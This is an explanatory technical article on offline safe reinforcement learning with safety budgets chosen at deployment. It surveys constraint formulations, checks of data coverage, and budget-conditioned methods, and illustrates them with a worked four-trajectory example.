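# Offline safe reinforcement learning with safety budgets chosen at deployment

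## What it means to set a safety budget when the policy runs

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed set of past records, and must then act well while keeping some measure of harm or resource use under a limit. Most early methods fix that limit before training. Newer methods let an operator set the limit, called the safety budget, when the program is deployed, and the same trained program has to stay within whatever budget is chosen. Lin, Tang and colleagues gave this problem one of its first full treatments in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (2023).

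### Rewards, costs and four recorded runs

In reinforcement learning, a decision maker called the agent observes a state at each step (for a car, its position, speed and surroundings), takes an action (such as braking) and receives a reward, a number that scores how well the step served the task. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run from start to end, and its return is the total reward. Many papers multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

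The usual mathematical model of all this is the Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function, which assigns each step a non-negative number for unsafe or resource-hungry behaviour, and a budget b for the total. For a trajectory τ with rewards r and costs c, the two totals are

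R(τ) = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)  and  C(τ) = Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ).

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of self-driving cars to argue for keeping cost separate from reward, rather than subtracting it and maximising the difference. Large driving datasets exist, but it is hard to write a single reward function that captures good driving, and it is far more natural to treat traffic law as a limit than as a term in a sum.

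A small example makes the later arithmetic concrete. Suppose the records contain four trajectories, in these proportions:

| Trajectory | Probability | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 0.2 | 6 | 12 |
| D | 0.1 | 8 | 30 |

Costs here are undiscounted, and the environment is deterministic, so the agent's actions alone determine the trajectory. The probabilities describe the behaviour policy, the policy or mixture of policies that produced the records. Return and cost rise together in the table. Lin and colleagues report roughly the same pattern in their simulated walking and running tasks, where speed helps earn the reward and is also the cost.

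### Learning from records alone

In some settings, a learning program can't be allowed to try out risky manoeuvres. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) takes the Singapore Strait as its case, a crowded waterway with narrow lanes, anchorages and land close by. Ships there broadcast their positions, speeds and headings all day, which creates a very large record of how people navigate the strait. Offline learning uses such a record without any further contact with the environment. The risk therefore comes at deployment rather than during training, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes as posing essentially no risk because the agent does nothing in the real world.

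The learned policy may take actions that the records do not contain. A learning method has to estimate the consequences of an action, typically as a value, which is the return or cost to expect after taking that action in a given state. The estimate is based on data where the records hold many examples of the action, but elsewhere it is an extrapolation. An optimiser searching for the highest value therefore tends to choose actions whose values were overestimated. An agent that could still experiment would try such an action, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot. This mismatch between the state-action pairs in the records and those the new policy would visit is called distribution shift, and Lin and colleagues consider it the main issue of offline learning.

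A model fitted to the four trajectories in the example might predict a return of 9 and a cost of 3 for a fifth trajectory, E, that nobody recorded. Nothing in the data contradicts this prediction, which makes E look better than the other four.

Liu and colleagues explain that errors in estimated cost are especially harmful because each estimate is compared with a fixed budget. If every estimated return is too high by the same amount, the ranking of trajectories doesn't change and the optimiser still picks the right one. The same kind of error in cost can change which trajectories meet the budget. If the budget is 10 and every estimated cost is 3 too low, trajectory C, which really costs 12, appears to cost 9 and passes. If the estimates are too high instead, the policy becomes too conservative and rejects trajectories that are within budget.

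The common remedy is to hold the new policy close to the behaviour policy, and this takes a measure of closeness. Many methods use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a planned distribution q over trajectories and the recorded distribution p it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(τ) log( q(τ) / p(τ) ).

The measure takes the logarithm of how many times more probable a trajectory is under the plan than in the records, and averages this over trajectories drawn from the plan. Identical distributions give zero. A plan that drops D and keeps A, B and C in their old proportions gives log(1/0.9), about 0.11, a small departure. Always running C gives log(1/0.2), about 1.61, and always running D gives about 2.30. Any plan that puts weight on the unrecorded E gives infinity, because the formula then divides by zero, and this makes the measure useful offline. The order of the two distributions also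 matters. For the plan that drops D, swapping them so that the average runs over the records gives infinity instead of 0.11.

Lin and colleagues require KL(q‖p) ≤ ε, where ε is a chosen divergence limit. With ε = 1, the agent is allowed to drop D but not to run C every time. A tight limit therefore makes the estimates more trustworthy but lowers the agent's return.

### One model for every budget

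With these pieces the problem fits in one line. For every budget b in some range, find a policy π(a | s, b) that

maximises the expected return, subject to C(τ) ≤ b for every trajectory the policy can produce,

and do so with one trained model that receives b as an input. This is the form in Lin and colleagues, who ask only that the set of possible budgets be bounded. Liu and colleagues, working on the same problem in the same year, let the budget run from the smallest recorded trajectory cost to the largest, and put the limit on the average cost, a difference that turns out to matter a good deal. In the example their range goes from 0 to 30. At budgets of 0, 5, 12 and 30 the best recorded returns are 2, 4, 6 and 8. A policy built for 12 overspends if the operator can only afford 5, and wastes an opportunity if the operator can afford 30.

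Lin and colleagues give two examples, of which advertising is the more natural. Different advertisers set different budgets as they go, and the platform has to decide at once how to spend each budget across display channels. The other example is a car on a road whose conditions change quickly, so the limits on speed, acceleration or safe distance change too. It fits the formal problem less well because a speed limit applies at each moment and does not add up over a journey. Wachi and colleagues accordingly treat changing speed limits as constraints on single steps. The car example does illustrate a limit that changes during a run. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, include such changes in the formal problem by giving successive stretches of a run their own limits.

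Lin and colleagues consider training a separate policy for each budget but find no good way to space the budgets. A fine grid requires training many policies, and a coarse one leaves most requested budgets between two grid points. In their advertising trial, the budgets ranged from 20 to around 2000, which ruled out retraining the fixed-budget methods for each one.

An operator also cannot change the budget of a policy trained for a single one. Many fixed-budget methods rely on a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is a penalty on each unit of cost. The policy maximises return minus λ times cost, and training raises λ while the estimated cost is over budget and lowers it otherwise. With λ at 0.2, the four trajectories score 2, 3, 3.6 and 2, so the policy prefers C, which suits a budget of 12. With λ at 0.3, they score 2, 2.5, 2.4 and −1, so it prefers B, which suits a budget of 5. The finished policy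 reflects the λ that training settled on and does not take the budget as an input. Varying the budget during training does not help either. Liu and colleagues warn that this can make λ unstable and cause learning to diverge.

The idea of feeding the budget to the policy predates its offline version. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents on randomly drawn budgets and obtained one policy for a set of budgets, but their agents learned by interacting with the environment. In *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024) still described adaptation to new limits without retraining as under-explored. By 2026, Chen and colleagues listed six offline methods that adapt this way and added their own.

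### On average, or in every run

"Stay within the budget" has two readings, and the example pulls them apart. Under the behaviour policy the average cost is

0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.1 × 30 = 6.9.

With a budget of b = 12, the policy therefore satisfies the average constraint, E[C(τ)] ≤ b, with room to spare. But it violates the per-trajectory constraint, which requires C(τ) ≤ b with probability one, because one run in ten is D, which has a cost of 30.

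A policy that optimises under the average constraint has a reason to overspend now and then, so overspending is not just an accident of how the records came about. With the budget raised to 15 and a free choice among the four trajectories, an agent that must stay within budget on every run does best by choosing C each time, for a return of 6. If only the average must stay within budget, the agent can choose C five times in six and D once in six, for an average cost of exactly 15 and an average return of about 6.33. The extra return comes entirely from the runs of D, each of which costs double the budget. Wachi and colleagues describe the same trade-off more generally, noting that constraints that must hold with probability one usually bring more safety and less reward.

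*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a middle course, a probabilistic constraint, which requires the chance of exceeding the budget to stay below a set tolerance. With a budget of 12 and a tolerance of 15 per cent, the behaviour policy in the example passes. It would also pass if D had a cost of 3,000, because the constraint limits only how often the budget is exceeded, regardless of the amount.

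Most offline work limits the average cost, as Wachi and colleagues found in their survey. Liu and colleagues, Brahmanage and Kumar, and Chen and colleagues all bound an expected cost. Safety claims have to be read closely because "with high probability" can describe a limit on the average cost or on the cost of each run. A theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees safety with high probability, meaning that the expected cost of every policy selected for execution stays within the limit. An appendix states that single runs may still exceed it. Among the offline methods here, only TREBI, the planner from Lin and colleagues, constrains every trajectory. In theory it satisfies the constraint with probability one, but this guarantee relies on accurate cost estimates, and nearly 15 per cent of its runs in the advertising trial broke the constraint.

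Which reading an application needs depends on whether a run under budget can make up for one over budget. A company that pays the electricity bill for a fleet of delivery robots can use the average, because the bill pools all the runs. An electric car driving to a charging station needs the limit to hold on every trip, because charge left over from one trip doesn't help a driver stranded on another. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses this car as an example of a cumulative limit, with energy use as the cost and the battery as the budget. Sootla and colleagues give examples with more serious consequences. A landing procedure that succeeds 99 times in 100 may not be good enough, and a car that keeps to its lane on average can still cause a catastrophe. Ship navigation also seems to need a limit on every run, but the method that Brahmanage and Kumar apply to it guarantees only the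 average.

Advertising is an intermediate case. Each trajectory is one advertiser's day, and a good day for one firm does not compensate another for a bad one, so the constraint formally applies to each trajectory. But a breach means lost money and goodwill, and a platform might reasonably accept a low rate of breaches.

### The remaining budget

Once a run is under way, the original budget is no longer the number the agent needs. It needs the remaining budget. Without discounting this is plain subtraction: start from 10, incur a cost of 1, and 9 is left. With a discount factor γ the rule is

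next = (current − cost) / γ.

If the remaining budget is 10, the cost is 1 and γ = 0.99, the next value is 9 / 0.99, or about 9.09. A further cost of 1 brings it to 8.09 / 0.99, or about 8.17. Sootla and colleagues derive this rule by subtracting the discounted costs so far from the initial budget and dividing the result by γᵗ. Measured from the start of the run, a cost at step t is discounted by γᵗ; the division rescales the remaining budget so that the cost counts in full at that step. The agent can update the remaining budget from its current value and the latest cost alone, so a designer can add it to the state and treat it like any other observation.

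When costs are discounted, the remaining budget grows after each step with zero cost. At γ = 0.99, a budget of 10 grows to about 10.1 after one such step and about 27.3 after a hundred. The agent may then incur a cost of 27 and still be within the original budget of 10. An operator who wants to limit the total cost to 10 should therefore set γ to 1 for the cost. Lin and colleagues do this in four of their seven simulated environments and use 0.99 in the other three.

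If costs are never negative, the remaining budget can never rise, so a run keeps to its budget exactly when the remaining budget never falls below zero. Wachi and colleagues prove formally that a limit on the total is therefore equivalent to a check at every step. This doesn't hold in the advertising trial, where the constraint is a minimum return on what the advertiser spends. Lin and colleagues encode that minimum as a negative cost with a negative budget, so the remaining budget starts each day below zero and rises as sales come in. A negative remaining budget at noon therefore doesn't mean that the day will end in violation.

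Tracking the remaining budget does not by itself keep the agent safe. If 2 is left and a cost of 5 is unavoidable, the agent will exceed its budget however accurately it tracks it. Before each action, the agent must also check whether the lowest-cost way to finish afterwards still fits the remaining budget. Brahmanage and Kumar show that this check and exact tracking are enough in a deterministic environment, but they can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose 6 is left and an action has no immediate cost, but the lowest cost of finishing afterwards is equally likely to be 0 or 10. The expected cost is 5, so the action passes the check, yet half the time the agent needs 10 and has only 6. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use a different budget update, which also depends on the state the agent has reached, and prove that it restores the average constraint. Under the per-trajectory constraint,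 the agent would have to reject the action.

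## Checking that the recorded data can support a budget

A policy can do the task within a budget only if the recorded data contains, or at least implies, a way to do so. Before training, developers can learn a lot about whether the data meets this condition from just the return and cost of each recorded trajectory.

### Plotting return against cost

The simplest check is a scatter plot with one point per trajectory, with cost along the horizontal axis and return up the vertical one. Liu and colleagues add three functions inspired by multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems whose goals pull against each other. For a budget b and a cost c they are

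PF(b) = the highest R(τ) among trajectories with C(τ) ≤ b,

IPF(b) = the highest R(τ) among trajectories with C(τ) ≥ b,

RF(c) = the highest R(τ) among trajectories with C(τ) = c.

The Pareto frontier (PF) is the best recorded return among trajectories whose cost is within the budget. The inverse Pareto frontier (IPF) is the best recorded return among trajectories whose cost is at or above the budget. The reward frontier (RF) exists only at costs that some trajectory incurred. In the four-trajectory example, no two costs are equal, so RF is each trajectory's own return. PF also has a value between those costs. For example, at a budget of 10 it is 4, the return of B. PF never falls as the budget grows, because a larger budget only adds trajectories to choose from.

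The frontier gap at budget b is PF(b) − IPF(b), where PF(b) is the best return within the budget and IPF(b) is the best return at or above the budget. At a budget of 5, these are 4 and 8, so the gap is −4. At a budget of 12, they are 6 and 8, so the gap is −2.

A negative gap means that the most rewarding behaviour in the records breaks the budget, so a learner that only maximises return will tend to break it too. The best safe policy then probably has a cost right at the budget, where a small error in estimated cost is enough to cause a violation. A positive gap means that the most rewarding recorded behaviour is within budget, so ordinary offline learning that ignores cost may be enough. For instance, if D had a return of 3 instead of 8, the gap at a budget of 13 would be +3. Liu and colleagues conjecture that, within one task, a smaller gap makes the best policy harder to find.

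They tested this on two simulated tasks, in which a four-legged "ant" and a drone earn reward for moving fast between two boundaries. From each dataset they deleted the trajectories that exceeded a budget of 10 and had higher returns than those exactly at the budget. As a fraction of the highest recorded return, the gap rose from −0.040 to 0.189 for the ant and from −0.281 to 0.102 for the drone. They then trained three standard offline methods, all of which ignore cost, on both the full and the reduced data. They divided cost by the budget, so values above 1 exceed it. With the reduced data, the average across the two tasks fell from 3.58 to 0.97 for one method, 4.20 to 0.85 for another and 1.08 to 0.28 for the third.

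This is decent evidence about the sign of the gap but weak evidence about its size. Deleting the high-cost, high-return runs removes the behaviour that a return-maximising learner would copy, so some improvement was bound to follow. Two of the six policies trained on reduced data still slightly exceeded the limit, at 1.03 and 1.19. One of the six trained on full data was already well within the limit, on the drone task, where the gap was more negative.

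A gap close to zero does not guarantee that a learner will stay within budget either. In a task with a running car, the gap was only −0.005, yet one sequence model that received the cost limit as an input incurred nearly twelve times the budgeted cost. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes a learner can hardly improve on the returns in its data. This model earned a slightly higher return than the best recorded trajectory by exceeding the budget.

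They also assume that some policy could reproduce every trajectory in the data. Each frontier is a maximum, so one lucky run can distort it. Adding a lucky run with a return of 8 and a cost of 5 to the example would change the gap at a budget of 12 from −2 to 0.

### How much of the recorded behaviour fits the budget

The frontiers don't depend on how often each kind of run appears in the data. PF(12) is 6 whether C makes up a fifth of the runs or one in a million. But when a method has to stay close to the data, that frequency can determine whether a budget is achievable.

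Lin and colleagues derive a condition that does depend on frequency. Let P be the share of recorded behaviour that stays within the budget: 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 in the example at budgets of 0, 5 and 12. A plan that respects the budget in every run must give no weight to the remaining trajectories, and this alone moves it away from the data. To find the smallest possible move, take the recorded distribution p, remove the over-budget trajectories and scale up the rest so that they sum to one. The result is p_b(τ) = p(τ)/P. For any plan q that uses only trajectories within the budget,

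KL(q‖p) = Σ q(τ) ln( q(τ) / (P · p_b(τ)) ) = KL(q‖p_b) − ln P.

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p_b. The safe plan closest to the data is therefore the recorded behaviour with the unsafe runs cut out, and its divergence is −ln P. Lin and colleagues reach the same result with Lagrange multipliers. A safe plan within the divergence limit ε exists exactly when −ln P ≤ ε, which is to say when

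P ≥ e^(−ε).

| Budget | P | Smallest ε for any safe plan | Average return of that plan | Best recorded return within budget | ε needed to obtain it every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 2 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.86 | 4 | 1.20 |
| 12 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 3.56 | 6 | 1.61 |

With ε = 0.3, only the budget of 12 is possible. With ε = 1, all three budgets are possible, but meeting the condition guarantees only that a safe plan exists, and that plan may not be good. At a budget of 12, the closest safe plan averages a return of 3.56, well below the 6 that C would give. The part of ε left after subtracting −ln P can be used to improve the return.

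If only 5 per cent of recorded behaviour fits the budget, ε must be at least 3.0. In the example, a limit this loose would let the agent run even D every time, so it would not restrict the choice among recorded trajectories at all. A designer who raises ε to make one rare budget possible loses much of the protection at every other budget, unless the limit varies with the budget.

P can mostly be estimated by counting. In the theory, p is the distribution that the behaviour policy would produce in an environment reconstructed from the data, so it includes runs that cross from one recorded trajectory to another at a shared state. When states are continuous, exact matches are rare, so the natural estimate of P is the share of recorded trajectories that stay within the budget.

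Preprocessing can change that share without changing the frontiers. Liu and colleagues thin their datasets by dividing the plot of return against cost into a grid and keeping a fixed number of trajectories from each cell. If this thinning made the four trajectories in the example equally common, P at a budget of 0 would drop from 0.4 to 0.25 and the required ε would rise from 0.92 to 1.39.

A planner also starts from a particular state, and few recorded runs from that state may have stayed within the budget even if a large share of all runs did. Where there is enough data, P is worth computing separately for groups of similar starting states.

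There is no published cut-off for P. The limit ε is part of the theory, but the planner that Lin and colleagues built uses a fixed weight on return instead. P is therefore more useful for comparing budgets and datasets than as a pass-or-fail test.

### Low budgets that defeated every method

Lin and colleagues call their condition mild because records usually come from several policies whose trajectories vary in cost. That doesn't seem to hold in some of their own tests. In some tasks, including those with the standard simulated robots Hopper (one leg) and Walker2d (two legs), going faster raises both return and cost. They set the maximum budget for each dataset to the average cost of an unconstrained planner, and tested budgets of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of that amount.

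The planner kept almost every run within budget at 60 per cent and above. At 40 and 20 per cent, on some datasets, none of the five methods compared kept even its average cost within budget.

They suggest a shortage of low-cost trajectories as one possible cause, and the differences between datasets support this. Each robot has three public datasets. "Medium" comes from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" contains everything recorded while that policy was learning, and "medium-expert" adds runs by a fully trained policy to the medium data. Medium-replay has the lowest returns of the three and therefore more low-cost trajectories. The planner kept to low budgets better with medium-replay data than with either of the others.

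The planner did worse on the medium-expert data even though its budgets there were larger. For Walker2d, 20 per cent of the maximum was 32 with medium-replay data and about 47 with medium-expert data. For Hopper, it was 28 with medium-replay data and about 34 with medium-expert data.

However, the paper reports no value of P for these datasets, so the connection to the coverage condition is an inference. A high P can also be misleading. In the standard versions of both tasks, a fall ends the run, so a robot that falls after a few steps incurs very little cost. Its run counts towards P but contains no example of walking slowly. Such runs form a cluster in the scatter plot with low cost and almost no return.

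When P is very small for the lowest budgets in the planned range, the easiest response is to stop offering those budgets. The alternative is to record or generate more low-cost trajectories.

### Generating cheaper trajectories

*OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) treats this shortage as part of a wider problem called safe dataset mismatch. A dataset is "tempting" if the policy that generated it had a higher return than the best safe policy, and "conservative" if that policy had both a lower return and a lower cost than the best safe one. Keeping a new policy close to tempting data pushes its cost over the budget, while keeping it close to conservative data keeps its return below what the budget allows.

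Yao and colleagues tried sampling trajectories with high return and low cost more often. This worked when the data covered the full range of behaviour, but it did not work well on tempting data, because reweighting cannot add trajectories that nobody recorded. In the example, it could make A as common as desired but could never produce a trajectory with a cost of 8. Reweighting also makes coverage look better than it is. Doubling the copies of A raises P at a budget of 0 from 0.4 to 0.57 without adding any information, so P should be calculated from the original records.

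OASIS generates new data instead. It trains a diffusion model that takes a target return and a target cost and turns random noise, step by step, into a short sequence of states. The designer sets the target cost according to the budget, and each generated sequence begins at a recorded state. A second model infers the action that leads from each state to the next, and two others estimate the rewards and costs. An existing offline safe method, in this case one with a Lagrange multiplier, then trains on the generated data.

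The tests used tempting data from six simulated tasks, with a budget of 20. The Lagrangian method's average cost was 1.96 to 5.19 times the budget, depending on the task, when it was trained on the original records, and 0.02 to 0.89 times the budget when it was trained on the generated data. With data from a simpler generator, whose output hardly changed with the targets, the method's average cost was within budget on only one task. The gain therefore seems to come from controlling the cost of the generated data, not just from having synthetic data.

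Some training runs exceeded the cost limit even though the average across runs did not. In a task where a car drives in a circle, normalised cost averaged 0.89 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.59, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit. The same is true of the running drone, whose cost averaged 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.54, and which earned only 13 per cent of the best recorded return. Yao and colleagues say that zero violations remain hard to achieve with imperfect data.

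Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the policy can exceed its budget. The proof assumes that some choice of targets makes the generated states resemble those of the best safe policy, which is doubtful when the records contain very few safe runs. The generated data also suit only one budget, so the method as tested needs a new dataset and new training for each budget. A designer could generate data for many budgets and train a single policy on all of it, but Yao and colleagues did not test this.

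### Records without violations

Data can also be too safe to show what leads to a violation, and neither check detects this. If every recorded run has a cost of zero, P is 1 at every budget, and the frontier gap is undefined at any positive budget because no trajectory lies above that budget.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such records arise in robotics. A supervisor stops the robot whenever it is about to hit something. The last recorded state has no cost, but the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. A method that learns only from recorded costs treats this state as safe.

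Their remedy, PROCO, creates the missing examples in simulation. It first fits a model of the environment's dynamics to the records. A large language model then writes a cost function from a plain-language description of the safety rule, with instructions to make it stricter than the rule. The function must flag all of a small set of known unsafe examples (at most 100), and the share of safe records it flags must fall within a preset range. If it fails either test, the language model receives the results and tries again. PROCO then simulates short runs from recorded states, adding some noise to the actions for variety, and keeps the runs that contain a violation. It uses these runs to learn which recorded states lead unavoidably to a violation. Because the cost function is strict, violations begin closer to the recorded states, so the simulations can be shorter and errors in the dynamics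 model have less time to build up.

Xue and colleagues removed all but 100 unsafe examples from each of 17 benchmark tasks, keeping those to check the cost function. They then trained three existing methods, CAPS, FISOR and LSPC, with and without PROCO. CAPS is the policy-switching method of Chemingui and colleagues, used here with its limit set to zero. FISOR and LSPC are designed to avoid all violations. Returns are scaled so that the worst recorded trajectory scores 0 and the best scores 1.

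| Method | Tasks within the limit, without → with PROCO | Average normalised cost | Average normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 → 15 of 17 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 → 12 of 17 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 → 8 of 17 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

The fall in cost is large. FISOR's results also depended heavily on the data. It stayed within budget in five of six tasks on the tempting data of Yao and colleagues, which contained many violations, but failed in all 17 tasks when the data contained none.

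However, FISOR's return with PROCO was 0.03 or less in six of the 17 tasks, about the level of the worst recorded run, so some of these policies may be safe mainly because they achieve so little. Policies counted as "within the limit" can also miss the formal goal of zero cost, since the tests accept an average of up to 10. PROCO still made FISOR safer when Xue and colleagues restored part of the unsafe data. When they restored all of it, PROCO improved safety but reduced return somewhat.

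Another limitation of PROCO is that its cost function flags some states that the actual safety rule would allow. This does little harm when the goal is to avoid violations altogether. But if the operator chose a budget above zero, such as 12, the false flags would count against it, and the policy would be held to fewer violations than the operator had allowed.

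## Policies and value functions that take the budget as an input

Once the records can support a range of budgets, the designer must decide how the policy will follow the one the operator chooses. The simplest solution is to train a separate policy for each budget and load the right one at deployment. The alternatives are to train once, with the budget or something derived from it as an input.

### One policy per budget

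A policy for a single budget usually comes from training with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the penalty per unit of cost. Written out in full, the problem is

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π:  E[R] − λ(E[C] − b).

Training chooses the policy π to maximize this expression and λ to minimize it, so λ rises when the bracket is positive and falls when it is negative.

The formula also shows how errors in estimated cost change the budget that training enforces. If every estimated return is twice the true value, λ settles at twice its proper level and the best policy stays the same. But if every estimated cost is 3 too low, the bracket becomes E[C] − (b + 3), so training solves the problem for a budget 3 units larger. Training can't correct this, because λ responds only to the estimated cost. The error matters more at small budgets, since it turns a budget of 30 into 33 but a budget of 5 into 8.

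Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, traced such errors to distribution shift. Their method, CPQ, treats actions missing from the dataset as unsafe and learns reward values only from safe transitions. In later tests with a budget of 5, CPQ exceeded the limit on three of eight tasks and earned almost no reward on three others.

Those tests come from Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced a newer Lagrangian method called O3SRL. It folds the multiplier into the reward at each step:

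r′ = r − λ(c − (1 − γ)b).

The term (1 − γ)b is a constant allowance per step whose discounted sum over an infinite horizon is b. Any standard offline RL algorithm can maximise r′ when the multiplier is held fixed.

Adjusting the multiplier λ is harder because it normally requires off-policy evaluation, estimating from the records how a new policy would perform. Errors in these estimates can build up when training repeats this step many times. O3SRL avoids off-policy evaluation by allowing only a few values of λ (five between 0 and 5 in the main tests) and choosing among them with a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which option works best. The algorithm keeps a probability for each value and updates it after every ten training steps.

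The proof bounds the distance from the minimax solution by the sum of the offline learner's error and two terms that scale as √(K/T) and 1/K, where K is the number of multipliers and T is the number of rounds. However, this bound applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, whereas the tested program keeps only the last one.

The main tests used a budget of 5 on eight tasks from DSRL, the public benchmark on which most offline safe methods are compared. O3SRL was the only one of nine methods to keep its average cost within budget on all eight. BEAR-Lag, an older Lagrangian method, exceeded the budget on seven, with costs 7 to 30 times the limit.

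The averages hide at least one unsafe policy. On the running-drone task, O3SRL's normalised cost averaged 0.68 over three trained policies, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, two of the policies must have had almost no cost and the third a cost of about twice the budget.

An experiment with fixed multipliers shows what the bandit adds. In a task where a drone flies in a circle, with a budget of 5, the five multipliers gave these results:

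| Multiplier | Normalised return | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (0) | 0.90 | 18.18 |
| Second | 0.86 | 16.52 |
| Third | 0.55 | 2.47 |
| Fourth | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Highest (5) | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| O3SRL | 0.49 | 0.23 |

O3SRL hardly improved on the fourth multiplier here, but a designer who couldn't run the policies would not have known to choose that multiplier. The improvement was larger at a budget of 40, where O3SRL's return was 0.65 and the best fixed multiplier that stayed within the limit had a return of 0.52.

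The designer still has to choose the range and spacing of the multipliers. When the largest multiplier was 2 instead of 5, the same drone's cost at a budget of 5 rose to more than 13 times the limit. At a budget of 40, evenly spaced multipliers gave a return of 0.45, and reaching 0.65 required a grid with more small values. A new budget therefore requires a new training run and perhaps a new grid.

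### Letting the policy divide its own budget

Boutilier and Lu proposed budgeted Markov decision processes in 2016 so that one policy could serve an interval of budgets. Their version needed a finite set of states and known dynamics. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

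The state becomes a pair (s, β), where β is the current budget. The action becomes a pair (a, βₐ), where βₐ is the budget the policy sets for the next step. The policy can therefore choose how to divide its budget among the possible next states, rather than just subtracting what it has spent. Among policies whose expected cost stays within β, an optimal policy has the highest expected return and, if several tie on return, the lowest expected cost.

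Learning relies on a Bellman operator, a rule that revises the value of an action now from the values of the actions that could follow. Here each value has two parts, Q = (Qᵣ, Q_c), for return and cost. The budgeted operator is

𝒯Q(s, β, a, βₐ) = (r, c) + γ E[Q at the next state, averaged over the greedy choice there].

A greedy policy in ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action with the highest value, while a budgeted one picks the mixture of actions that has the highest expected return and an expected cost within the budget. Carrara and colleagues find this mixture by plotting each action's cost against its return, drawing the upper edge of the convex hull around the points, and mixing the two actions at the corners on either side of the budget. In the four-trajectory example, a budget of 10 falls between B (cost 5) and C (cost 12). The weight on C is (10 − 5)/(12 − 5) = 5/7, so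 the policy has an average cost of 10 and an average return of about 5.43. Because the constraint applies only to the average, the policy exceeds the budget whenever it picks C, which is five runs out of seven.

Repeatedly applying a Bellman operator is certain to converge if the operator is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of values closer together by at least a fixed factor. The budgeted operator has the optimal values as a fixed point, but Carrara and colleagues prove that it isn't a contraction.

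A small change in estimated costs can cause a large change in value. Suppose the budget is 5, one action costs 4.99 and returns 0, and another costs 5.00 and returns 10. The greedy choice is the second action, with a value of 10. If both estimated costs rise by 0.01, only the first action fits the budget, and the value drops to 0.

Carrara and colleagues conjecture that the operator contracts when return changes with cost at a rate below 1/γ − 1. With γ = 0.99, return can rise by only about 0.01 per unit of cost. In the four-trajectory example, the rise between neighbouring trajectories is 0.11 to 0.40, although this figure depends on the units of reward. Their algorithm converged in their experiments on simulated spoken dialogue and driving.

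The algorithm's offline use is limited because it gathers its batches of data by interacting with the environment, deliberately exploring the whole range of budgets. A second limit is that it has to compute a convex hull for every sample in every round, which is its most computationally demanding step. The budget is a single number beside a state that may contain hundreds, so Carrara and colleagues give it a separate input layer to keep the state from outweighing it. Other designs can also use this layer.

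### Supplying the multiplier or the remaining budget

BCORLE(λ), a method for allocating coupons in online retail, takes the Lagrange multiplier λ as input instead of the budget. Training covers many values of λ, and the policy π(a | s, λ) becomes more cautious as λ rises. When an operator sets a budget, a bisection search finds the matching λ. It tries the midpoint of the range, keeps the upper half if the estimated cost is over budget or the lower half if it is under, and repeats.

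With the four trajectories and a budget of 10, a search between 0 and 1 first tries 0.5, which selects A, at a cost of 0. It then tries 0.25, which selects C and exceeds the budget, and 0.375, which selects B, at a cost of 5. The search converges to 2/7, where the choice switches from B to C. B is the best trajectory it can select within the budget, so half the budget goes unused unless the policy mixes B and C.

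Some behaviours also cannot be selected with any multiplier. If C's return were 5 instead of 6, B would beat it whenever λ exceeded 1/7 and D would beat it whenever λ was below 1/6, so no multiplier would select C. The search would then choose B again for a budget of 12. The search also depends on estimated costs, so a biased estimate again shifts the budget that the operator gets.

Sauté, the method of Sootla and colleagues, adds the remaining budget to the state. Once the budget has run out, a large penalty replaces the reward at every step. This is meant to keep every run within budget, but a finite penalty only discourages overspending. If an action adds 2 to the return and has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the budget, the total penalty must exceed about 200 to deter the agent. A very large penalty makes the values drop sharply where the remaining budget reaches zero, which is where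 a small estimation error matters most.

Brahmanage and Kumar object that Sauté needs live runs to track the budget. A designer could assign hypothetical budgets to recorded runs and calculate the penalties from them, but the learned values would still have to reproduce the sharp drop that occurs when the budget runs out, without any trial runs to correct errors.

### Conditioning the actor and critics on the limit

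Many reinforcement learning methods have an actor, which is the policy, and critics, which estimate the value of its actions. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces CCAC, a method that gives the actor and the critics the budget as an input. CCAC sets the starting budget of each recorded trajectory to that trajectory's total cost and reduces the budget as the cost accrues. Trajectory C in the example starts with a budget of 12 and ends with 0.

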